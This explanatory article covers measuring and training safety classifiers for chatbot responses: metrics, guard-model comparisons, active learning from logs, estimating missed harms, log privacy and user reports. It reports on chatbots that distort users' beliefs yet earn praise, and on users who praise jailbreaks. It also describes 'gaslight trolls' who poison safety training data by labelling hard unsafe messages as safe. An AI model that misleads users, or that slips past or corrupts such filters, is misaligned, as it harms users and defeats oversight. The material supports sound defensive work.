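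Exact match and Hamming loss have similar problems. Exact match counts a response as correct only if every label is right, so one wrong profanity label counts as much as failing to flag a bomb recipe. Hamming loss is the share of individual label decisions that are wrong. It is low even for a tagger that never flags anything, because most labels don't apply to most responses.

The way researchers average results across test sets can determine which model scores highest. Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model that generates reasoning before its answer, on five sets of text responses. Both models have an average F1 of 81.3% if each set counts equally. Na weights the sets by size, which puts ResponseGuard ahead by 79.7% to 78.8%.

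Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenAI's published results for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing precision and recall helps organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. Operators of text filters could publish the same breakdown by dialect or language.

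Some measures don't require choosing a threshold. To calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, a researcher sorts the responses by score and lowers the threshold past them one at a time. A common version, average precision, averages the precision measured each time the threshold reaches a truly harmful response. If five responses are, from highest score to lowest, harmful, safe, harmful, safe and safe, the precision is 1 at the first harmful response and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83.

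Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the harm's prevalence. An area of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a test set that is half harmful but impressive for a harm found in 0.03% of traffic, so figures from different test sets aren't directly comparable.

The area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, doesn't depend on how common harmful texts are. It equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random safe one. However, it covers every false-positive rate, including many that no operator would accept. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, with and without written reasoning. The ROC areas were almost identical, at 0.882 and 0.879. But when the model could flag at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 24.1% of the harmful ones with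 reasoning and 36.1% without.

### Iris against seven open models

Ovalle and colleagues report each model's F1 score and its recall under a false-positive limit. The F1 figures below use each model's normal verdict or a threshold of 0.5. The next two columns give recall when each model could flag at most 5% of safe items. For Qwen3Guard, "controversial" verdicts count as harmful.

| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught | Compute relative to Iris |
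|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5% | 71.0% | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 78.4% | 73.9% | 43.2% | 66.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 81.3% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 10.0 |
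| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2 |

The last five models in the table reason before they answer, and some of them lose a lot of recall when the limit on false positives is tightened slightly. When DeepSeek could flag up to 10% of safe requests, it caught 87.3% of the harmful ones. At 5%, it caught barely half as many. Its normal verdicts already flag 8.6% of safe requests, so a threshold that meets the 5% limit has to separate texts that nearly all score close to 1. Iris gives more intermediate scores, and its recall on requests fell only from 88.6% to 78.6%.

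GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B's normal verdicts flag only 4.8% of safe requests, so it meets the 5% false-positive limit without a stricter threshold and ties for second place. On responses, its normal verdicts flag 10.1% of safe ones, and the stricter threshold needed to meet the limit cuts its recall to 35.4%.

Iris's lead is large, but its makers built the test set. They wrote the test requests around the same taxonomy Iris was trained on, while most rivals were given the policy in their instructions and Qwen3Guard used its own policy. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same items they used for scoring, but choosing thresholds on separate items changed no model's recall by more than 1.2 percentage points.

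Iris did less well on the public benchmarks. On the original labels, Shieldstral had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris on requests (81.9% versus 81.6%) and a clearly higher one on responses (85.3% versus 82.0%). Iris overtook it only after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with Iris's policy. Iris's lead is therefore meaningful for operators with a similar policy, but others should test both models on their own traffic.

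A limit of 5% is also generous, since it allows 50,000 false flags per million safe responses. Ovalle and colleagues don't report recall at limits of 1% or below.

### Why reasoning can cost recall

Chegini and colleagues at Apple studied the stricter limit in October 2025, and their results support Ovalle and colleagues' explanation. They trained Llama-3-8B to classify requests and responses, then compared its answers with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the model could flag at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of the harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without.

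The researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning to see how the probability of an "unsafe" verdict changed. For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all false alarms, it rose steadily as the model wrote. By the end, the model's wrong verdicts looked as certain as its correct ones.

Detection fell most on responses. With reasoning, the model caught between 19.0% and 27.3% of harmful texts on the four sets of requests, but at most 8.4% on any of the five sets of responses, and none on two of them. One of those two was XSTest, which has only 368 safe responses in the version Ovalle and colleagues used. A 1% limit on false flags allows only three there, so a fourth overconfident mistake can reduce the share of harmful responses caught to zero.

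Na found the same clustering in GuardReasoner-VL-3B. 99.8% of the model's scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% limit.

Several remedies help a little:

- Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence gave 15.5% recall at the 1% limit, compared with 16.8% when they used the probability of its verdict. Without reasoning, the verdict's probability gave 30.6%.
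- Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on one set of requests from 21.5% to 40.1%. Skipping the reasoning still worked better.
- Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well for detecting false claims. For safety, it beat skipping the reasoning by at most 1.3 percentage points in the five ordinary language models tested, and it means running the model twice.
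- Running the reasoning several times and counting the votes probably won't produce useful intermediate scores. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL-3B redo its reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed.

But reasoning isn't always harmful. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B caught 66.1% of harmful requests at high effort and 40.6% at low effort, although the two runs used different software builds. A reasoning model can also be a sensible second check. Suppose the filter in the self-harm example passes its 10,267 flags to a slower model that confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then get about 743 responses, including 243 real cases, and precision would rise from 2.6% to 33%. This assumes the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

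### Why benchmark scores say little about live traffic

Many models now score above 95% on several public benchmarks once researchers remove the disputed labels. Ovalle and colleagues conclude that these tests are nearly saturated, meaning they can no longer separate strong taggers from each other.

High scores mean even less when the test contains no safe examples, because a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 99.0% for its 0.3-billion-parameter model on the requests in HarmBench, a popular benchmark, but none of those requests are safe. Similarly, the 99% jailbreak recall that opus-research first reported came from a test of 200 jailbreaks and nothing else.

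A benchmark can also stop being informative well below 100%. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores between 78.7% and 82.9% for six of the company's models on its own 2022 test set. Better models may not score much higher if the labels follow a different policy, and Iris's makers rejected a quarter of that set's harmful labels for this reason. OpenAI's report also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy.

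Models with similar scores for detecting harm can differ widely in how often they flag harmless text. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' own guard model with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The two score within a percentage point of each other on detecting harm, but on harmless requests written to sound harmful, the developers' model flagged 9.8% and Qwen3Guard flagged more than twice as many.

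Prevalence makes the biggest difference to measured accuracy. About 46% of the requests and 44% of the responses in the public benchmarks that Ovalle and colleagues used are harmful. In their own test set, 24% of responses are harmful, and Iris's F1 of 89.0% there corresponds to a recall of about 95% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. If only 0.03% of live responses were harmful in any way, a filter with these rates would flag 285 harmful responses and about 57,900 safe ones per million, for an F1 of about 1%.

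The false-positive rate on the test set is too pessimistic an estimate for real traffic, because researchers wrote many of the safe test items to be borderline, while most real responses are recipes, emails and code. The true rate could be far lower, but measuring it requires a test on real traffic.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that its new child-abuse classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52 is 1.9). Comparing flags can't reveal harm that both tools miss. An operator can estimate that harm only by also checking what the filter let through.

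## How do production logs become training examples?

A chatbot's production log contains real conversations and the scores the tagger gave them. It is the best source of new training examples because it shows what people ask this chatbot and what it writes back. But the log has no human labels, and harmful responses are so rare that annotators reading at random would find few. Operators therefore use active learning, in which the current tagger helps choose the texts that people label next.

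### OpenAI's loop

Many later systems resemble the one that Markov and colleagues described for OpenAI's 2022 tagger. It repeats these steps:

1. OpenAI takes a large random sample of production text and masks personal details that could identify someone.
2. The latest version of the tagger scores every text in the sample.
3. Three routes select texts for labelling. One picks at random from the whole sample. Another picks at random from texts that score above a threshold for some label, which are likely to be harmful. The last picks texts that score close to 0.5, where the tagger is least sure.
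4. OpenAI combines the selected texts and reweights them by their metadata, so that one common kind of text doesn't crowd out the rest. The weights follow the square root of the number of texts. If one source supplied 10,000 texts and another 100, the ratio between them would shrink from 100:1 to 10:1.
5. Annotators label the texts, and OpenAI retrains the tagger, which then scores the next sample.

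OpenAI changes the mix of routes over time, depending on how traffic shifts and which labels most need to improve.

Texts that score near 0.5 are useful because, as the loss calculation showed, an example changes the tagger more when the gap between its score and the true value is larger. A harmful text that already scores 0.99 barely changes the tagger, while a text that scores 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 whichever way annotators label it. A harmful text that scores 0.01 has the largest gap of the three, but a search for high or middling scores will never find it.

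### What the selection found

Markov and colleagues compared this strategy with purely random selection. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current tagger scored 500,000 production texts, annotators labelled about 2,000 of them, and OpenAI retrained the tagger on the enlarged set. The table shows how many of the selected texts had each label. The results don't separate requests from responses.

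| Label | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

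Over three rounds, or about 6,000 labels, these shares amount to roughly 111 examples of self-harm instead of five, and 40 of threatening hate instead of two. The ratio of 22 for threatening hate is very approximate, because one more such text in the random sample would have cut it to about 13. But the share of every label rose at least tenfold, so the overall advantage is clear.

The tagger trained on the actively selected texts also improved more on every label. OpenAI measured this on about 5,500 production texts and ran each strategy only once. If it drew those texts at random, only about five of them concerned self-harm, and the results for the rarest labels could easily be noisy.

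### Why public data isn't enough

In the comparison of training sets described earlier, adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised the area under the precision-recall curve for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. The final tagger also scored higher than the one trained only on public data for sexual content (0.943 against 0.698), which the public data already covered fairly well, and for harassment (0.453 against 0.258), although its harassment score is still poor. However, production labels cost more than public datasets and raise more privacy problems.

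Some of this gain may come from having more data, since OpenAI didn't test adding 60,000 more public examples. But the synthetic examples had barely helped with self-harm, which suggests that the kind of data mattered more. Markov and colleagues note that their production texts were usually much longer than the public ones, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Many of the production texts also contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

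Unlabelled logs can also help. In one experiment, OpenAI gave the tagger 100,000 unlabelled production texts along with its labelled data. A second network, called a critic, was trained to distinguish public texts from production texts using the hidden vectors. OpenAI trained the tagger to make this difficult, so that what it learned from public labels would carry over to production text. With public labels only, this technique raised the self-harm figure from 0.063 to 0.281. When the tagger also had labelled production texts, it added only 0.011 for self-harm and lowered the hate figure from 0.843 to 0.818. The technique is most useful for an operator who has logs but hasn't yet had them labelled.

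### Newer loops

Google has tried choosing texts by comparing them with each other, instead of relying on scores near 0.5. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises one such method, which isn't specific to chatbots. A language model labels a large pool of texts, and software clusters the ones it called harmful and the ones it called safe. Experts label only the confusing examples where the clusters overlap. After retraining, the process repeats. Google replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts. Such large reductions depend on the experts agreeing with each other, and the psychiatrists' ratings showed that they may not.

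Another approach starts from known failures and looks for similar texts. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google filter for adverts that are offensive only in combination with a search, such as a "night out dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old. Google links adverts with similar images and landing pages, then spreads the "offensive" label along these links from a small human-labelled set. Adverts that the label reaches strongly enough help to find borderline pairs of searches and adverts for training. People labelled several thousand of these pairs for a large teacher model, which then labelled millions for the small live model. In a live test, the new filter let through over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the old one at the same false-positive rate, although another Google model made those judgements.

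*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at the security company Sangfor that uses real failures mainly as patterns for new examples. Once staff confirm a new problem, language models use at least 30 examples of it to generate about 4,000 more, half harmful and half safe. Sangfor's guard model checks both requests and responses, but the new examples include single requests as well as complete exchanges, so the results don't show how well the model performs on responses alone.

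All these systems use language models for some of the labelling, which risks training the filter to repeat its own mistakes. If an operator retrained the self-harm filter in the first example on its own flags without checking them, 60% of the new "harmful" examples would be safe, because the filter's precision is only 40%.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber has a stronger model judge logged requests and responses without seeing what the filter decided, so it can't defer to the filter. People then review the cases where the two models disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the models agree, because both can make the same mistake. Uber uses the confirmed errors mainly to rewrite the filter's written policy, not to retrain the filter, but the same checks would work for training data.

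Uber also removes duplicates and limits how many examples can come from one source, so that one persistent attacker can't supply much of the data. It keeps related examples, such as messages from the same conversation or attack campaign, together in either the set used to improve the filter or the set used to test it. Otherwise the filter could score well in the test by recognising near-copies of examples used to improve it.

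Two other systems check model-written material before reusing it. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a moderation system compares new posts with stored cases, and moderators audit a sample of its logged decisions against the current policy as the store grows. *PinSieve* (2026), which covers content quality at Pinterest rather than harm, found that explanations written by a teacher model needed review before going back into training. Reviewers could keep, repair or drop each one.

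### Blind spots in the log

If an operator stores only the responses that users saw, the log leaves out everything the live filter blocked. A tagger retrained on that log would be trained on harms the old filter missed but few of the kinds it caught, and might stop catching those kinds. Kumar and colleagues therefore sample both the adverts that Google showed and those its filters rejected. A chatbot operator can do the same by keeping some blocked responses.

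Confident misses are harder to find. Suppose 500,000 responses include 50 about self-harm that all score near zero, perhaps because they use slang the tagger wasn't trained on. Only random selection can choose them. If 700 of the 2,000 responses sent to annotators each round are chosen at random, each of the 50 has a 0.14% chance of selection, and annotators would find one about every 14 rounds.

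A second model can search for these misses more efficiently. *Lattice* (2026) runs a general safety model over new conversations alongside an operator's specialised filters, and treats anything that only the general model flags as a possible gap in the filters. But as Ming and colleagues note, this method can't find attacks that the general model also misses. Google tries to reduce the risk of shared blind spots by giving the model that judges its live tests a different design from the teacher, but both are built from Gemini and could still share some mistakes.

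Random selection is therefore worth keeping even though it finds little harm. It is also the simplest way to measure how much harm the filter misses. The actively selected texts don't provide a direct measure because harmful texts are overrepresented among them. In OpenAI's experiment, about 40% of the actively selected texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

### Estimating what the filter missed

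Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a million responses. Reviewers check a random 200 of the flagged responses and a random 5,000 of the rest, with these invented results:

| | Responses | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 999,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 400 |

The estimated recall is 600 ÷ (600 + 400), or 60%. But the estimate of 400 misses is based on just two responses. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.24 to 7.2 per 5,000, or about 48 to 1,443 misses in total, which gives a recall between 29% and 93%. The sample of flagged responses adds a little more uncertainty.

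The interval is too wide for the operator to tell whether the filter is excellent or poor. Checking 50,000 unflagged responses and finding 20 harmful ones would narrow the range to between 49% and 71%, but the checking would take about 417 hours at 30 seconds per response. These figures also combine all harms, and two cases spread over 14 labels would give almost no information about recall on fraud.

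The operator can estimate the number of misses more precisely with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious responses at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose 19,000 of the unflagged responses have middling scores and contain 300 of the 400 misses, while the other 980,000 have low scores and contain 100. Reviewers check 1,000 from the first group and 4,000 from the second. Each harmful response they find in the first group then counts as 19 (19,000 ÷ 1,000), and each one in the second counts as 245. The estimated total is still correct on average, and its standard error falls from about 283 to 174. A purely random sample would need about 2.6 times as many labels to be this precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, which contains the confident misses.

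Pinterest measures harmful content in a similar way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight of

w = C(s + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from an existing model and ε is a small constant. The weight determines how likely the item is to be chosen, and the final estimate divides by that likelihood to undo the bias. The constant ensures that an item with a score near zero can still be chosen. A chatbot response usually has only one reader, so C would be 1 and only the score would matter. Pinterest doesn't rely on user reports for this, partly because people rarely report harmful content they went looking for.

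How much labeling this saves depends on how well the scores predict mistakes. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined grouping with weighted selection in simulations on image and tabular data. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. For a classifier that predicted loan defaults, 500 were as informative as about 710 random ones. In a medical dataset where the scores predicted mistakes poorly, weighted selection without grouping did slightly worse than random selection.

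Mistakes by the people or models doing the labelling can matter even more than sampling error. Suppose a language model checks the 5,000 unflagged responses and wrongly calls 0.1% of the safe ones harmful. It would report about seven misses instead of two, and the estimated recall would fall from 60% to 30%. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

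Here f is the labelling model's false-positive rate and r is its recall. With seven positives in 5,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the corrected share is 0.044%, close to the original 0.04%. But if the false-positive rate were 0.12%, the corrected share would be half as large. Measuring the rate precisely enough to distinguish these two values would take roughly 96,000 responses already known to be safe. Having several people recheck the seven positives is much easier and removes most false alarms, although it can't recover harmful responses that the labelling model missed.

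### Privacy

Annotators have to read each response they label, and often the conversation before it. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and crimes, and the conversations most useful for training a tagger to detect self-harm are among the most private.

Markov and colleagues write that OpenAI obtained consent from every customer whose data it used to train its moderation models, and let customers opt out. But a customer may be a company, and its consent isn't the same as consent from the people who use its chatbot. Opt-outs can also skew the training data if people who discuss sensitive subjects are more likely to refuse.

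Masking names and addresses helps protect privacy, but someone who describes their job, town and divorce may still be recognisable. Masking can also remove the evidence for a label. If every home address is blanked out, a tagger can't learn to recognise responses that reveal one. Replacing real addresses with invented ones would preserve the example without revealing anyone's real address.

OpenAI considered its tagger extremely unlikely to leak training data, because the tagger outputs only scores. Leaks are harder to rule out for guard models that write text, since language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. For most operators, though, the stored log is probably a greater danger than the model.

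Such a log can be put up for sale if the company that holds it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, along with chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In November, 42 attorneys general objected that the plan didn't require a buyer to honour the existing privacy policy, gave users no way to delete their data before the transfer, and didn't stop the buyer from reselling the data (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

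The sale also involved records created for safety. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) cites a statement from California's attorney general that the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. A tagger's scores can therefore be sensitive personal data, especially when they suggest that someone is suicidal.

The attorneys general quoted a promise in Character.AI's privacy policy not to sell personal information. The company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a winning bidder for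 the platform, at more than $32 million. The sale still needs court approval. The company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. That would only partly meet the objections.

An operator can limit this risk by storing less. Uber's routine monitoring records decisions and totals without the text of conversations. Pal and colleagues say that when Uber keeps text to improve the filter, it keeps only a sample, redacts or shortens it, restricts access and deletes it after a fixed period. A live tagger already scores each response, so an operator could choose at that moment which ones to keep. The recall estimate above needed only 5,200 of a million responses, or about 0.5%.

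Once an operator deletes a conversation, nobody can relabel it. In *Case as Judge*, when the policy changes, moderators search the stored cases for those affected and update their labels. An operator who discovers a new harm may also want to search old logs for earlier examples. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full log within weeks and, with the users' consent, keep a small, redacted set of labelled examples for longer.

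## How useful are user reports as training data?

User reports help operators find harmful responses that the tagger scored near zero, which are otherwise hard to find in a log. Reports are much less useful as ready-made labels, because users miss most harmful responses and many of the responses they report turn out to be fine.

### What a report contains

To report a ChatGPT response, a user taps the thumbs-down button under it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts, according to OpenAI. Someone who receives a link to another person's conversation can report that conversation too. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says they must describe the problem but don't need to sign in. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found that ChatGPT's reporting system falls short of baseline expectations,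 according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

A user report usually consists of a thumbs down, a reason from a short menu and perhaps some free text. The menu rarely matches the tagger's taxonomy. One option, "Safety or Legal concern", could cover every label Iris has. Mistral AI, a French chatbot company, offers more specific categories on its form, including harmful speech and violence, but asks users to choose only the closest one. A user who reports a response that abuses an ethnic group and calls for an attack on it has to leave out one of the two harms. An operator that trains on such a report should therefore mask the other labels instead of treating them as negatives.

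The free text can be more valuable than the menu choice because it can describe a harm that has no label yet. For example, a user might write that the chatbot talked them out of taking their medication, which doesn't clearly fit any of Iris's 14 labels. A tagger can't score a harm missing from its taxonomy, so a few comments like this may be the first sign that it needs another label.

### Users who wanted the harmful answer

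Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets a good one has no reason to complain, and may even praise it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback that users typed into two public collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers used Perspective to score requests for toxicity, comparing those that led to praise with those that led to criticism and a random sample. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an improper request. In one collection, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, and users meant the praise to encourage the chatbot to continue.

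Other users don't notice the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot, received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it.

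These aren't standard harm labels, and users rated whole conversations. We also can't tell from the study how the same users would have rated a safer response. Still, the study and the praise for jailbreaks are together a good reason not to use a thumbs up as a "safe" label. A missing report is even weaker evidence of safety, since most users never rate most responses.

Reports could also help operators find safe responses that a filter wrongly blocked, but users seem to complain about refusals rarely. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both collections, and that the share was about the same whether users had praised the response, criticised it or given no feedback.

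### What happened with BlenderBot 3

The main public experiment with user reports involved BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that a user who gave a response a thumbs down chose one of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot apologised and sometimes asked the user to say in their own words what it could have done better.

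A safety classifier checked each response before the user saw it, and if it flagged the response, the chatbot changed the subject. Any inappropriate response that a user saw was therefore a production failure.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 2.8 million responses from roughly the first three months. Users marked 2,272 of them (about 0.1%) as inappropriate. Three crowdworkers judged each of these, along with samples of the other responses, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

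| User's feedback | Responses checked | Judged good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% |
| Nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Other complaint | 1,390 | 70.5% |

A response marked inappropriate was about three times as likely to be bad as one with no feedback, so the reports contained useful information. But if Meta had used each of these reports as a "harmful" label, at least 46% of the labels would have been wrong by the crowdworkers' standard. The share was probably higher, because some of the bad responses may have been nonsensical rather than harmful.

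Trolls, meaning users who give false feedback out of malice or carelessness, don't seem to explain most of these errors. In conversations where the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, crowdworkers judged 50.0% of the reported responses good. In ordinary conversations the figure was not much lower, at 44.0%. Honest disagreement probably explains many of the errors. The crowdworkers may also have been wrong in some cases, for example when a user recognised an insult that they missed.

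Users also failed to report most of the inappropriate responses. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the chatbot's responses inappropriate, which would be about 30,400 of the 2.8 million. Users marked 2,272 responses as inappropriate, and at most 1,231 of those (54.2%) were bad, so users reported no more than about 4% of the inappropriate responses.

Xu and colleagues then tested how well feedback works as training data. They trained classifiers to predict whether a message was good or bad and evaluated them on messages where all three crowdworkers agreed.

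| Source of the labels | Number of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 94,428 | 80.7% |
| Users, with unreliable ones removed | fewer | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers | 22,928 | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers and reliable users | | 89.2% |

A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' labels was better than one trained on four times as many labels from users. Adding the users' labels to the crowdworkers' raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and on a separate test of safe and unsafe messages it lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%. Both scores on the separate test are poor, because about 90% of the messages in the collection used for that test are safe, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would do about as well.

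Meta retrained BlenderBot's safety classifier on messages from the live chatbot that people had labelled, including both users' messages and the chatbot's responses. On that kind of data, the classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe messages rose from 51.4% to 98.4%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the old classifier was running when Meta collected the data, so the unsafe messages in it were ones the old classifier had missed. F1 also fell from 86.2% to 78.7% on an older set of deliberately difficult messages. Even so, the live conversations clearly contained useful training examples once people had labelled them properly.

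### Filtering out the trolls

An operator that can't check every report could try to remove the unreliable ones automatically. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark, SafetyMix, to test ways of doing this. They took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. They kept the correct labels for honest users and reversed 80% of the labels for ordinary trolls.

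All the filtering methods start much like OpenAI's search for wrong labels, by comparing each user's label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. The researchers tried four ways of using the comparison:

- Filtering by message removes every message where the label and the prediction disagree.
- Filtering by user removes everything from a user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
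- The combined method removes the worst users, then removes suspicious messages from the users who remain.
- The weighted method gives each message a score that depends partly on the user's other messages.

The weighted score for a message x is

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g

where f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a label with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.80 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.45 if they average 0.2. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the first label and remove the second.

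The table shows the error rate of the final safety classifier when none of the users were trolls and when half were. The last column is for "gaslight trolls", who submit only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| Method | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
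| By user and message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Weighted score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by user alone did worse than filtering by message. It discards the 20% of labels that a troll got right and keeps every wrong label from a user who stays below the limit. The combined method can use a more lenient limit for users because it checks their messages afterwards. It found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, compared with 69% for filtering by user alone. However, 46% of the data it removed was good, compared with 33% for filtering by user alone. With no trolls, it lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

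Gaslight trolls got through every filter, and all four methods in the table made the classifier worse than no filtering did. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages, so the model saw nothing that contradicted the trolls. This is a serious weakness for chatbots, because a user who jailbreaks one and then praises the harmful response leaves much the same kind of data, even if they aren't trying to corrupt the training data.

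SafetyMix is a small, artificial test. Each training set had only 200 messages, the trolls were simulated, and real feedback is unlikely to come from trolls half the time. The messages were not chatbot responses, and each had a single safe-or-unsafe label. Ju and colleagues say they didn't study multi-label feedback. They did test the weighted method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot users, where it identified poor-quality messages better than judging each message alone did.

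Filtering by user also requires the operator to know which reports came from the same person. Anthropic unlinks feedback from user IDs before using it, and OpenAI accepts some reports from people who haven't signed in. An operator could replace each ID with a random code, which would keep one user's reports together without revealing their name. That gives users less privacy than removing the link, since a set of conversations can identify someone more easily than a single one.

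### Why a consistent troll can be useful

If several people rate the same message, an operator can estimate how reliable each person is without training a language model. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) does this with a rater-effects model, a method borrowed from essay marking, where some graders are stricter than others. The model estimates each person's habits and corrects for them.

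The model assumes that every message belongs to one of two groups, and that each user has a fixed chance of labeling a message "safe" in each group. It estimates these chances from the messages that users have in common, then works out which group each message probably belongs to.

If a troll who gives the wrong answer 95% of the time calls a message safe, the odds that the message is unsafe rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. An honest user who is right 95% of the time provides just as much information by calling the message unsafe. A troll who answers at random provides no information, because multiplying the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, doesn't change them.

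Ilagan tested this with 50 simulated users and 200 messages, each rated by five users. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy, and always beat a majority vote, when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. It was highly inaccurate, and sometimes did worse than the vote, when that many users were trolls who mostly answered at random.

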